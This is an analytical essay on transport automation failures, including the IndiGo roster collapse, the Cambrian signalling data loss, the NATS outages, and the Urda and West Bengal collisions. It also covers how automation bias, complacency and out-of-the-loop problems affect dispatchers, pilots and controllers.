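Business Today (2026) and Deccan Chronicle reported that the committee also cited deficiencies in software support. Neither account identifies the program or the defect, so it is unclear whether the software was an optimiser or followed fixed rules. An airline can remove the slack from its rosters with either, or with a spreadsheet. The regulator found a lack of reserves, but it is only a guess that an algorithm removed them.

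IndiGo first blamed a combination of small technical faults, weather, congestion, the winter timetable and the new rules. The Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026) reproduces an application in which the airline described a "one-off event" with partly unforeseen causes and said that the regulator had reached the same conclusion. But according to Business Today's account of the findings, the committee blamed systemic failures and rejected external shocks as the sole explanation. The new rules were also foreseeable, because an airline can check whether it has enough pilots to meet a published limit before the limit takes effect.

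To get flights moving again, the regulator exempted IndiGo on 5 December from two safety provisions until 10 February. One defined night duty, and the other set tighter limits on duty time, flying time and landings during such duties (Patel, 2026, *IndiGo now fully prepared to implement FDTL norms, informs DGCA*). The airline, still recovering from a crisis, could therefore roster pilots for longer than the new rules allowed during the night hours when the body clock makes people least alert.

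In return, IndiGo had to send hourly flight data and regular performance reports, and inspectors sat in its operations control centre. This monitoring would reveal cancelled flights and might reveal breaches of the remaining rules, but it did not measure how tired the pilots were. IndiGo's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026) shows that most of the airline's fine was a daily penalty for breaking the new duty rules between 5 December and 10 February. Oddly, these were the same 68 days as the exemption.

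The exemption plausibly makes flying less safe, but the effect has not been measured. Pilots' groups regard the whole approach as dangerous. The Federation of Indian Pilots told the government that six pilots had died on duty in three years, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Pilots’ Body Urges Immediate Enforcement Of Flight Duty Time Rules*, though that number alone does not show that fatigue killed them. IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, argues that the rules raise costs and make Indian airlines less competitive, according to Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules*.

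Airlines have kept their relief from the rest rules after the emergency ended. *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (Sam, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulator postponed full implementation of the rules to 31 March 2027, the third extension. The regulator has said it will not ease the rules after that, according to *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

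### The Cambrian Coast line, October 2017

Sometimes the crew is rested but the driver's information is wrong. The Cambrian lines in Wales have no lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre, located in the Machynlleth control centre, sends each train permission to proceed and its speed limits. A screen in the cab displays the limits, and equipment on the train enforces them.

In October 2017, seven temporary speed restrictions were in force on Britain's Cambrian Coast line, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see an approaching train. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, reconstructs how the restrictions disappeared. The software was conventional, with no optimiser or machine learning.

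Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train requested a stretch of track that it had already given up to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself as a precaution, which happened 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary restrictions, which were held in volatile memory, so a separate server had to send them again, but this time it failed.

Before letting trains run, the signallers followed procedure and compared the restrictions on their screen with a printed list. That night the screen showed every restriction with a green flag, meaning it was in force, and the button for resuming service was active. But the part of the server's program that should have sent the restrictions to the radio block centre had stopped working. The same part supplied the screen, which therefore still showed the data from before the restart.

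There were two clues, but neither was much use to the signallers. The server displayed an error message on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. The flags also came back all at once instead of one by one, but the signallers did not have to watch them return.

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed the server to the second of four safety levels and relied on the signallers' check to reach the fourth. That check could work only if the screen got its information independently of the upload, but the written requirements did not include this condition. For a high-speed line in France, the company changed the equivalent computer to keep the restrictions through a restart. RAIB concluded that the same change in Wales would have prevented the loss.

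Trains started running at 07:17 the next morning, and three passed over the affected line without their drivers reporting anything. At about 10:02 a fourth train, on its way to Pwllheli, ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber. Someone at a crossing who can see 150 metres along the track (an invented distance) has 18 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h, but less than 7 seconds at 80 km/h.

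The driver of that train then reported a fault with the information on his screen, and a signalling technician found that no train was receiving the restrictions. Drivers also received the restrictions in a weekly notice and had to know them, so they could notice if any were missing from the screen. The first three drivers either did not notice the omission or did not report it.

The incident injured nobody. RAIB established that one software failure disabled both the upload and the check on it. A corrupted database probably stopped that part of the program, but this is less certain because staff deleted the database and the logs were overwritten during the repair. Simon French, RAIB's chief inspector, counted the incident among several "potentially dangerous" events on the line.

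### Overload, stranding and lost time

When the plan for air traffic fails, managers can protect controllers from overload by cutting the number of flights, as NATS did in August 2023 without a reported safety incident. The danger is greater when too few controllers are on duty and nobody reduces the traffic. In July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A single controller in Zurich was working two positions while his colleague rested, an arrangement that management had tolerated at night. Overload was one of several causes of the collision. Maintenance had also degraded the controller's equipment, and one crew followed his instruction to descend when TCAS, the collision avoidance system, had issued a command to climb.

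Stranded passengers are at risk mainly when they leave the protected part of the transport system. IndiGo's passengers were stuck in airports, where they were miserable but fairly safe, whereas some children in Louisville had to cross multilane roads to use their bus stops. On a railway, people who have waited for hours in a stationary train may climb out. Passengers did so near Lewisham in London in March 2018, while trains could still move and the conductor rail was live. Ice had stopped those trains, so the incident is evidence of the hazard but not that scheduling errors cause it. There is little evidence that scheduling errors have injured stranded passengers.

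A late driver may also take risks to recover time. Automatic braking prevents train drivers from speeding where it enforces the limit, but a bus driver can go faster. In April 2005, a train derailed at Amagasaki in Japan, killing 107 people, including the driver. He was running late after overshooting a station, and entered a curve far too fast where the older braking equipment did not enforce the speed limit. Japanese investigators thought he had probably braked late because he was listening to a radio conversation about his mistake and feared the company's punitive retraining. The timetable's part in the deaths is hard to separate from that of the company's discipline, which made a delay of about a minute matter.

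## Running the service when the automation fails

Engineers design most transport automation to fail safe. A train that loses contact with its control system brakes to a halt, and a program that finds an error in its own data disconnects itself, as NATS's flight-plan processor did in 2023. But passengers cannot stay in a stopped train indefinitely, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Someone has to decide when vehicles may move again and under what rules, often without the equipment that normally catches mistakes.

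Fallback working is the set of procedures people use to keep a service running, usually at reduced capacity, when automation has failed. On a railway, a controller may dictate a written authority to each driver by telephone. Air traffic controllers give the next sector by voice the information a computer normally sends, and crew schedulers go back to phone calls and lists.

Moving again can be more dangerous than the failure itself, because a controller's wrong order may go straight to a driver who follows it.

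When staff run the service badly after the automation fails, lost skill is one possible reason. To show that it was, an investigator would need evidence that staff could once do the task, that they had too little practice afterward, and that the lack of practice caused the mistake. Missing information, unclear procedures, a heavy workload or pressure to resume service can produce the same mistake in people who have lost no skill.

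### Why capacity has to fall

Suppose that 40 aircraft an hour pass through a sector, and that handing each one over by hand takes the controller 45 seconds longer than letting the computer do it. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The extra work in each hour is

$$40 \times 45 \text{ s} = 1{,}800 \text{ s} = 30 \text{ minutes}$$

If the ordinary work on each aircraft takes 60 seconds, the controller was already busy for 40 minutes of the hour. Manual handovers raise that to 70 minutes, so the controller falls 10 minutes further behind every hour. To bring the work back to 40 minutes, the number of aircraft $N$ has to satisfy

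$$N \times \frac{60+45}{60} \le 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \le 22.9$$

The sector can take 22 aircraft an hour, 45% fewer than before, even though the controller is just as skilled. A colleague could do the handovers instead, if the centre has one to spare, but the two would then have to keep each other informed.

Managers also have to cut traffic early. If they stop departures from an airport two hours away, flights that have already left will keep arriving for two hours.

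When the automation fails, railways lose capacity mainly because trains run more slowly. A train crosses a 10 km section in 3 minutes at 200 km/h and in 15 minutes at 40 km/h. If only one train can be in the section at a time, the line can carry at most 20 trains an hour at the higher speed and four at the lower. Anyone restarting a busy line therefore has a strong reason to want normal running restored.

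### London, 8 September 2026

On 8 September 2026, controllers at London Area Control, who handle aircraft above about 24,500 feet over England and Wales, lost some of their live flight data. The data come from the National Airspace System (NAS), a conventional program that stores flight plans and gives each aircraft the code that controllers' systems use to identify it.

According to Cyprus Mail, the program was processing a request for an identification code when a higher-priority request arrived, so it paused the first. This corrupted the flight data. If the second request had arrived one millisecond earlier or later, the update would have finished normally. NATS (2026) blamed an old software defect that nobody had known about. Testers can easily miss a defect that depends on such precise timing.

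The corrupted data led to a serious processing error, and the link between the NAS and the London centre's own system dropped. NATS had designed the link to drop in such cases so that an error in one system would not spread to the other.

Controllers could still see aircraft on radar and talk to their crews, but they had to arrange transfers to neighbouring centres by hand, using fallback procedures that NATS says they had practised. This took more work, so NATS limited the number of aircraft entering each sector and slowed or stopped departures in the UK and abroad. More aircraft were then landing than taking off, so airports filled up and some inbound flights had to divert.

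According to a Cyber Monitoring Centre study reported by Infosecurity Magazine, corrupted data first appeared at 10:00, all UK departures stopped at 12:45 and the link failed at 13:32, after which NATS declared a major incident. NATS's own account says its chief executive told officials about a major incident at 13:25, so it is unclear whether the link failed before or after the declaration. Engineers restored the system within three and a half hours, and the restrictions ended that evening.

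NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, 24% fewer than the roughly 8,000 it had forecast. That total includes hours of normal service, so the cut must have been deeper at its worst. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that 450,000 passengers had their flights cancelled or delayed by more than two hours. It put the cost to the UK economy at about £33 million, nearly all of which fell on airlines and other organisations rather than NATS. Airlines needed several days to recover.

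The controllers showed no sign of lost skill. They took over a task that a computer usually does, and NATS says safety was never compromised. Capacity fell, but even a fully practised controller needs extra time for a manual handover, so the fall is not evidence of lost skill. However, NATS was assessing its own performance, only eight days after the event. It promised a full report within 60 days on the root causes and its response, and Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, ordered an independent review by the Civil Aviation Authority. Counts of handover errors, or of how many aircraft each controller handled by hand, would be better evidence of the controllers' skill than the absence of an accident.

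The response may have been weaker outside the control room than inside it. After the 2023 failure, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Aviation regulator publishes independent review* recommended a forum where the whole industry could rehearse major incidents. After the 2026 failure, the Cyber Monitoring Centre still wanted a review of how well NATS, airlines and airports had coordinated, and whether earlier estimates of the outage's length would have helped.

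### Urda, 28 October 2026

Seven weeks later, 69 people died in Spain after a control centre restarted trains on the high-speed line from Madrid to Seville. LZB, the conventional train control system used on this line since 1992, normally uses a cable along the track to send each train its speed limit and how far it may go, and can apply the brakes. When LZB fails, trains run under lineside signals, a system called BSL. According to Sur in English's *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* (2026), these signals divide the line into sections that should normally hold one train each.

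LZB lost transmission at 8:31, according to Infobae's *AITAT recomienda implantar marcha a la vista y revisar protocolos* (2026), which covers the first recommendations by AITAT, Spain's transport accident investigation authority. Sáiz-Pardo's *Toledo train crash* (2026) reports that six trains stopped along about 63 km of line. The protection had worked up to this point.

Switching from LZB to lineside signals created a new hazard, because LZB can leave two trains standing in what is a single section under the signals. A red signal keeps a train out of an occupied section, but it cannot protect against a train already inside. AITAT therefore wrote that staff have to check and sort out the position of every train on the line before switching to the signals.

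At Urda, in the province of Toledo, a train of the operator Iryo stood at the station's entry signal. Behind it, in the same section, stood an AVE, a high-speed train of the state operator Renfe. The AVE's driver told the control centre at Atocha station in Madrid that the cab display showed a target speed of zero. In the drivers' rulebook this means that the track up to the next station's entry signal is occupied, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Los documentos que prueban el error en el protocolo ferroviario* (2026). The newspaper compares the form that the controller should have dictated with the one that the controller used:

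| | LZB3 | LZB-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable when | another train may be ahead in the section | LZB needs switching off and on again, and the section ahead is clear |
| Order to the driver | continue on sight to the next entry or exit signal | reset LZB and resume normal running |
| Highest speed | 40 km/h | 200 km/h |

Running on sight means going slowly enough to stop short of anything visible on the track. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At an illustrative deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a train needs about 90 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 2.2 km from 200 km/h, which is farther than any driver can rely on seeing a stationary train.

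At 8:36 the AVE received permission to proceed. Its driver asked whether it should really run normally, then went ahead. At 8:53 the AVE struck the Iryo train at a speed AITAT first estimated at 160 to 220 km/h, according to laSexta's *Informe preliminar de la tragedia de Urda*.

There had been 17 minutes to correct the order. Óscar Puente, then transport minister, said that a screen in the control centre showed both trains in the same section, one moving and one standing. He also said that controllers had cleared the entry signal for the Iryo train, so the signal before it showed green to the AVE instead of yellow. That would have been harmless if the Iryo train had left. Its driver had told the centre that she could not restart the on-board system, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Iryo se quejó en el Senado* (2026). Antena 3's *Última hora del accidente de trenes en Urda, Toledo, en directo*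 (2026), citing El Mundo, reports that she called up to four times. Three weeks earlier, Iryo's chief executive had told a Senate committee that his trains took a long time to get moving again after losing LZB.

Another driver prevented a similar mistake. Sáiz-Pardo reports that this driver also received an order for normal running and objected that the train had to run on sight. The controller agreed at once and changed the order, according to the same account. La Voz de Galicia's *La investigación revela que un tercer tren siguió circulando* (2026) reports that investigators have confirmed that a driver corrected a wrong order. This driver contradicted the controller, whereas the AVE's driver had asked a question. When the protection system is off, a driver who insists may be the last check on a wrong order, but a railway cannot count on every driver to insist.

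Puente, the minister, presented the order as one person's inexplicable error. In its first note, AITAT described a "chain of faults, instructions and actions" and said that the necessary barriers had not worked. La Voz de Galicia's *Transportes elimina las referencias a la «cadena de averías»* (2026) found that this passage was missing from the English version on the ministry's website. The passage did not establish the cause, since the investigators had left all hypotheses open. Even if Puente is right about the order, his account does not explain why one wrong order was enough.

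### Why the controller gave that order

Nobody has established why the controller chose normal running. At first the controller declined to give the police a statement, according to Onda Cero's *El trabajador de Adif que ordenó al AVE reanudar* (2026).

Unclear procedures may have contributed. AITAT wants the control centres' protocols to specifically cover the change from LZB to lineside signals, which suggests that they did not cover it well enough. Libertad Digital's *El Gobierno avaló en 2025 reanudar la marcha a 200 Km/h* (2026) claims that a February 2025 instruction from Adif, the company that manages the track, required drivers to run on sight in such cases, while the national regulation still allowed up to 200 km/h. The article is hostile to the government and relies on unnamed sources, so the claim needs confirmation. Still, the correct form existed, and at least one driver knew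 that the order had to be to run on sight.

An earlier incident also suggests a problem with procedure. In June 2024 a train left Cuenca station past a stop signal, and the automatic protection stopped it. The controller did not understand what had happened and told the driver to continue. A colleague then noticed what had happened. La Voz de Galicia's *La comisión de accidentes exigió sin éxito a ADIF en julio* (2026) reports that the only effective barrier was a controller's visual check that the track was clear. Investigators asked Adif to review how controllers authorise a restart, and the recommendation was still open at the end of 2025.

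Workload is another possible cause. The controllers' union says that one of its members once had to dictate 104 formal messages in a single shift, and that nobody can watch the screens while writing one down. That would be about one message every four and a half minutes over eight hours. The government replies that 16 controllers were in the room and only two hours into their shift, according to Infobae's *Adif exige Bachillerato, FP o cuatro años como auxiliar de circulación* (2026). That makes a long shift an unlikely cause, but it does not show how many of the 16 were dealing with the six stopped trains.

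The unions also complain of pressure to keep trains moving, and the police are examining whether it played a part. So far there is no published evidence that anyone pressed this controller to hurry.

The evidence for lost skill is even weaker. Puente described the controller as experienced. El Español's *Iryo pide a la Agencia de Seguridad Ferroviaria nuevos protocolos tras Urda* (2026) gives Puente's count of 170 LZB failures in 2026 up to the accident, or more than one every two days, so fallback working was still familiar on this line. However, a driver quoted in La Voz de Galicia's *Qué pasa cuando los sistemas ferroviarios de control dejan de funcionar* (2026) said that most failures are isolated and that a general outage is uncommon. A controller could therefore have had plenty of practice with single trains but almost none with six at once.

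The exchange with the other driver has more than one possible explanation. If the same controller gave both orders, the quick correction shows that the controller knew the rule but failed to apply it. A heavy workload could have caused this, and so could a lack of practice with the rule. To tell which, investigators would need the controller's training record and some idea of how colleagues perform in the same situation. Controllers have also complained that their older colleagues were replaced too abruptly. This might mean that newer staff never learned the work properly, but it would not explain an error by an experienced controller.

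Frequent practice at working around the automation can also teach people to skip checks. In February 2019, two trains collided head-on near Castellgalí in Catalonia, killing a driver. Investigators found that controllers had routinely used exceptional procedures that bypassed mandatory checks. Sáiz-Pardo writes that nine of the 12 departures the investigators examined were irregular. The controllers had also mistaken a correct indication that the track was occupied for a false one.

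### What Spain changed first

On 7 November 2026, AITAT recommended that after any failure of the main protection system on a high-speed line, trains should restart only on sight until the protocols have been revised. It stressed that this was a precaution and did not prejudge its findings. The measure makes every restart take longer, but it does not depend on a controller picking the right form under stress. A driver limited to 40 km/h can usually stop even if the order overlooks a train ahead.

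In guidance dated 13 November, the railway safety agency asked track managers to have another qualified person approve critical orders before a controller gives them, and to record each approval. El Español's *Seguridad Ferroviaria impulsa la doble validación en el control del tráfico* (2026) reports that the managers have six months to submit a plan, including the staff they will need. The second person helps most if they check the screen independently. Someone who only hears the first controller's description may approve the same mistake. The signallers on the Cambrian Coast line had a similar problem because the screen they checked drew on the failed program.

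Spain also plans to run fewer trains on the line until it has installed a newer protection system and completed a safety audit, provisionally in early 2027, according to La Voz de Galicia's *La jueza autoriza reparar la vía de Urda* (2026).

In early December the line was still closed and the investigation was continuing. AITAT had filled only nine of the 15 posts in its railway branch and had borrowed air and maritime investigators for a site visit, according to El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026). La Voz de Galicia's *La jueza del caso de Urda prorroga el secreto de sumario* (2026) reports that the court file remains sealed until at least 28 December. AITAT generally has a year to publish its final report, according to Antena 3's *La versión inglesa del informe de Transportes sobre el accidente de Urda*.

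### West Bengal, June 2024

An Indian inquiry had already examined a collision that followed a similar sequence of events. On 17 June 2024, a goods train ran into the back of the Kanchanjunga Express near Rangapani station in West Bengal, killing at least ten people, including the goods train's driver. The conventional automatic signals on that stretch had been out of order since early morning, and station staff were sending trains past them with written authorities.

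On the day of the accident, the head of India's Railway Board suggested that the goods train's driver had ignored a signal. A month later, the Chief Commissioner of Railway Safety, who led the inquiry, reached a broader conclusion in his provisional report. The station had issued form T/A 912, which lets a driver pass particular defective signals. For a long failure of the whole system, it should have issued form T/D 912, which allows only one train at a time between two stations. Under that form, the goods train would have waited at Rangapani until the express had cleared the line.

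The authority that the drivers received also didn't specify a speed. The railway's rule for passing a defective automatic signal was to stop, wait, and then proceed at no more than 15 km/h. Seven trains entered the stretch that morning under the same kind of authority. The commissioner found that only the Kanchanjunga Express, the train that was hit, followed the rule.

Six of seven crews read the same paper in a way the rule-makers did not intend, which is strong evidence that the fault lay with the paper or the training rather than with a single driver. The commissioner found both inadequate. He called the event an accident waiting to happen, and criticised how the railway had prepared drivers and station masters to work when automatic signals failed.

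The inquiry found inadequate training, which is different from lost skill. It did not show that these crews had once known how to handle such a failure and then forgotten, or that an earlier generation had handled it better. If the railway had relied on automatic signals and stopped teaching staff what to do without them, that would be deskilling in the broad sense, but showing this would require comparing the training before and after the signals arrived. Clearer forms and a stated speed limit would have helped in either case.

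The West Bengal case also makes procedure a more plausible explanation for Urda, since staff in both places had to choose between two forms with similar names, one of which assumed a clear line. This is only an analogy, because the form at Urda did state how to run the train, and the driver followed it.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

At Southwest, the scheduling software itself failed, with no risk of collision. A winter storm struck much of the United States shortly before Christmas 2022. Other airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest cancelled about 16,900 flights over the holidays and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation. The department later imposed a $140 million penalty on the airline.

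The airline used an optimiser called SkySolver to repair its crew rosters. Such a program requires the location of every pilot and flight attendant and a list of the flights that still need a crew. During the storm, the airline was cancelling flights faster than SkySolver could produce solutions, and a plan based on crew positions from an hour earlier was out of date by the time it was ready. Many crew members could report their location only by telephone, and some waited on hold for hours.

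Staff then rebuilt the assignments by hand. Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, told employees that they would make good progress and then a new disruption would undo it. A hypothetical example shows why working longer was not enough. Suppose 300 flights lack a crew, schedulers can fix 60 an hour, and new disruptions leave another 70 an hour without one. The backlog grows by 10 flights an hour. If the airline cuts its timetable by two-thirds and the number of flights losing their crews falls in proportion, to about 23 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 37 an hour and is gone in about eight hours.

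Southwest did much the same. For several days it flew only about a third of its schedule while it moved crews and aircraft to where it needed them, and it returned to nearly normal operation on 30 December. It could do this because no aircraft in the air depended on its schedulers' next decision, whereas NATS had to keep handling flights that were already on their way.

The schedulers lacked reliable information about where the crews were, and work was arriving faster than they could do it. These problems could explain the episode without any loss of skill, though some schedulers may well have been out of practice at building rosters by hand. The pilots' union blamed management for neglecting outdated systems, which would be a failure of investment. To show that skill had declined, Southwest would have to compare how many crews a scheduler could reassign in an hour before SkySolver and in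 December 2022, given the same information.

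## Accepting a machine's plan unchecked, and losing track of the traffic

Southwest's schedulers could see that their software had fallen behind. People have a harder job when the software produces one wrong plan among many sensible ones, or when it stops after handling the traffic well for an hour. Skilled staff get into trouble in both situations. They do so because of several different problems, and saying that they relied on the machine too much or had forgotten how to do the work doesn't distinguish between them.

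Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave none, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in taking over a task when they have not been following its current state. All three can occur in someone who has lost no skill.

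### An experienced dispatcher's morning

Maria is a hypothetical train dispatcher with 15 years' experience. She still plans a corridor by hand every week, so she has kept her manual planning skills. Her software forecasts conflicts and recommends which train should go first, as ADA-PMB does in Germany.

The software's position data for freight trains freeze about twice a week, so Maria is supposed to check them against the main control system every ten minutes. Between 09:00 and 10:00 she does this once, because the phone keeps ringing and the data have been fine for days. This is complacency, even if the data are right all morning.

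At 10:05 the software recommends sending a regional train into platform 3. Maria accepts the recommendation, even though she has read a notice that the platform is closed for repairs and the notice is still on her desk. This is automation bias. It would also be automation bias if two trains were heading for the same platform and Maria, who could see both on her screen, did nothing because the software gave no warning.

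At 11:00 the software stops. Maria can put a dozen trains in order by hand, but for the past half-hour her supervisor has had her arranging buses for the passengers of a broken-down train. In that time the software has held a freight train in a siding and swapped two platforms. Maria has lost track of the traffic, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and she needs ten minutes to find out where everything is. This happened because she was doing another job, not because she skipped a check or followed bad advice.

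An examiner could test whether Maria had lost her skill by giving her a complete and correct list of train positions and asking her for a plan. If her skill had decayed through lack of use, she would do badly even with the list and plenty of time.

Complacency is the hardest of these to establish, because someone has to decide how much monitoring the system's reliability warrants. Checking a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one is sensible. Suppose that a check takes Maria half a minute and always finds the error if there is one, that an undetected error costs 60 minutes of train delay, and that a minute of her time is worth as much as a minute of delay. If $p$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, a check is worth making when

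$$60\,p > 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{1}{120}$$

If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, she should check them all. If one in 200 is wrong, she does better to accept them unchecked, even though she will miss the errors. An investigator who finds one of those errors cannot conclude from it that she was complacent. But if an undetected error could kill someone, even a very rare error justifies the half-minute.

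Researchers can measure monitoring by counting how often operators look at the underlying data. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2015) traces this method to Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, and cites a study in which operators looked less often when the automation did more for them. The study shows that operators monitored less, but researchers would need a calculation like Maria's to tell whether they monitored too little.

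The Welsh signallers who restarted the Cambrian lines in 2017 fit none of these descriptions. They checked the screen as required, but it was wrong and they had no usable evidence of the error, so more vigilance would hardly have helped them.

The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) points out that staying vigilant while monitoring automation creates a high workload for operators and is difficult to sustain for long. A rule that requires dispatchers to watch a reliable program closely for eight hours may therefore be impossible for most people to follow.

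### Thirty pilots and a route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when a planning tool proposes a poor route. Their 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning the tool, then re-planned four flights that had run into bad weather.

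The tool could search for the shortest route within limits on turbulence and precipitation, and it calculated the altitudes that would burn the least fuel. But it treated the weather forecast as certain, so it counted a route as safe even if it passed a storm's forecast position by only a narrow margin.

Layton and colleagues randomly divided the pilots into three groups of ten. The sketching group drew their own routes by clicking on waypoints, and the computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and altitudes. The request group could also set limits on the weather they would accept and ask the computer for a route. The automatic group had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case.

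| Flight and route chosen | Sketching group | Request group | Automatic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Chicago area: computer's route close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet: faster route, north of the storm | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: computer's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans: shorter route, north of the storm | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

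The flight from Cheyenne was the test case in which the computer proposed a poor route. Thunderstorms covered much of the way, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000 feet. The proposed route went east, between two severe storms that might grow and merge. A route further west was better, and the computer would propose one if the pilot set it to allow light turbulence and precipitation.

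Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the eastern route chose it, compared with one of the ten who had to draw their own. With groups this small, the difference could be luck. If the tool made no difference and five of these 20 pilots would have chosen east anyway, no more than one of them would end up in the sketching group by chance about 15% of the time. The experimenters picked this case because the computer did badly on it, so the 40% who chose its route is not an estimate of how often pilots accept poor advice in service.

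The pilots who accepted the poor route had still looked at the weather and the alternatives. All ten in the automatic group examined the weather radar, and nine worked out detailed routes in more than one general direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. Several drew a western route but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes over its last third. They then took the eastern route because it was the one left, without considering what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

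This is automation bias with little sign of complacency. The pilots had the evidence and looked at it, but they judged the computer's route and their own by different standards. One pilot in the sketching group chose the same poor route without a suggestion from the computer, by picking one waypoint at a time and never comparing east with west. So the computer's proposal encouraged a faulty way of choosing that people can also use on their own.

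The flight from Portland gives stronger evidence that the tool changed how pilots thought. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took one that ran close to the storm. Only two in the sketching group did, and six of the others kept further north. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Pilots drawing a northern route had to zoom in and pick the next waypoint beside the storm, and at that point they began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Those who had a finished route mostly viewed it on the national map, where it looked fine.

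Either choice was reasonable on that flight, so the pilots who followed the computer made no mistake. Layton and colleagues objected to calling their behaviour over-reliance, because the word does not explain why they acted as they did. The layout of the task had led one group to consider the uncertainty and allowed the other to overlook it.

Drawing routes by hand also had drawbacks. On the flight from Oakland, four pilots in the sketching group chose a route south of the storm, into headwinds, that took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind display. On the flight from Cheyenne, one pilot drew a route around the storms to the east that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western one. An airline that removed the suggestions would get fewer plans that relied too heavily on the forecast, but more that wasted fuel.

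Pilots do not normally plan routes for a whole airline, so it matters that dispatchers reacted similarly. Smith and colleagues (1997) compared the same kinds of tool in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, using 27 airline dispatchers as well as 30 pilots. They concluded that a suggestion made early, while people are still working out the problem, affects how they see the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion can push them strongly towards a poor decision.

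Airlines now use tools of this kind, and the figures they publish are hard to interpret. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, a routing program, during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The rate alone doesn't show how carefully they checked. If ten of every 100 suggestions were poor, all ten could have been among the 32 that dispatchers accepted. To know how well they checked, the airline would have to count the poor suggestions they accepted and the good ones they rejected.

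### Understanding the method or understanding the plan

If people accept plans they should question, one obvious remedy is to teach them how the software arrives at its answer. In *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency*, Cegarra and Hoc (2008) tested this idea in manufacturing, where a program commonly builds the production schedule and a person repairs it when something changes. They use "complacency" to mean accepting the machine's proposals without question, so their results are also relevant to automation bias.

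They distinguished between a scheduler's understanding of the program's method and of its result. The method is the steps by which the program reached its schedule and the constraints that its complexity can hide. The result is a schedule laid out the way people who read schedules expect. A train dispatcher understands the method if she can follow how the solver weighed one delay against another, and she understands the result if the new plan shows every train in its usual place and a missing connection stands out.

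Understanding the algorithm's result was necessary for good performance and for limiting complacency, but understanding its method was associated with poor performance because the method took too much effort to work out. The same is plausible in transport. A dispatcher with two minutes to decide cannot retrace a calculation that took a commercial solver 60 seconds, but she can see that the plan sends a train to a closed platform.

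Knowing how the method works is still useful despite this finding. Someone who knows that ADA-PMB ignores shared crews knows what to check in every plan it produces, and can learn this once, away from the control room. A factory scheduler usually has more time than a dispatcher with trains approaching a junction, so the drawbacks of following the algorithm could be even greater on a railway.

### Taking over a task one has not been following

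A dispatcher can check every recommendation properly and still not understand the traffic when the software stops. She then lacks what researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. For example, she may know that train 412 is standing at a signal but not realise that it is waiting for a broken-down train, so she does not expect a queue to form behind it.

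Endsley and Kiris published an influential experiment on this in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by its designers. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept, from making every decision themselves to leaving all of them to the program. Then the program failed, and participants had to decide without it.

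People who had been less involved took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. Those working under full automation could still report what was in front of them but understood less of what it meant. Their reported workload did not reliably differ from that of people who kept more control, so fatigue from overwork is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people watching a decision being made take in information passively, without working out what it implies as they would if they had to decide themselves.

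They listed lost skill as a possible cause of the out-of-the-loop problem in general. It can hardly explain their own result, since a laboratory session is too short for a long-practised skill to fade. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can arise without a loss of skill.

Later work did not always agree. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people control a simulated task at various levels of automation, again with failures. Situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation, and the level of automation had almost no overall relation to how well people recovered. One possible reason is that automation can free people to follow the task but can also let them stop following it. Which effect is stronger may depend on which part of the work the machine does.

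### Signallers and automatic route setting

Railways offer a good place to test these ideas because British signallers have worked with automatic route setting, or ARS, since the arrival of screen-based signalling in the 1980s. ARS is conventional software that sets routes for trains from the timetable:

1. The signalling system detects an approaching train and identifies it.
2. ARS looks up the route that the timetable gives the train.
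3. It compares the train's position and delay with those of other trains that need the same track.
4. If two trains conflict, its algorithms decide which should go first.
5. ARS requests the route from the interlocking at the right moment.

A signaller can stop ARS from using a piece of track by placing an electronic reminder on it. This matters during disruption, when ARS may put trains in the wrong order or send one towards a closed platform. Its algorithms do not cover every circumstance, and the timetable may have changed since engineers wrote them.

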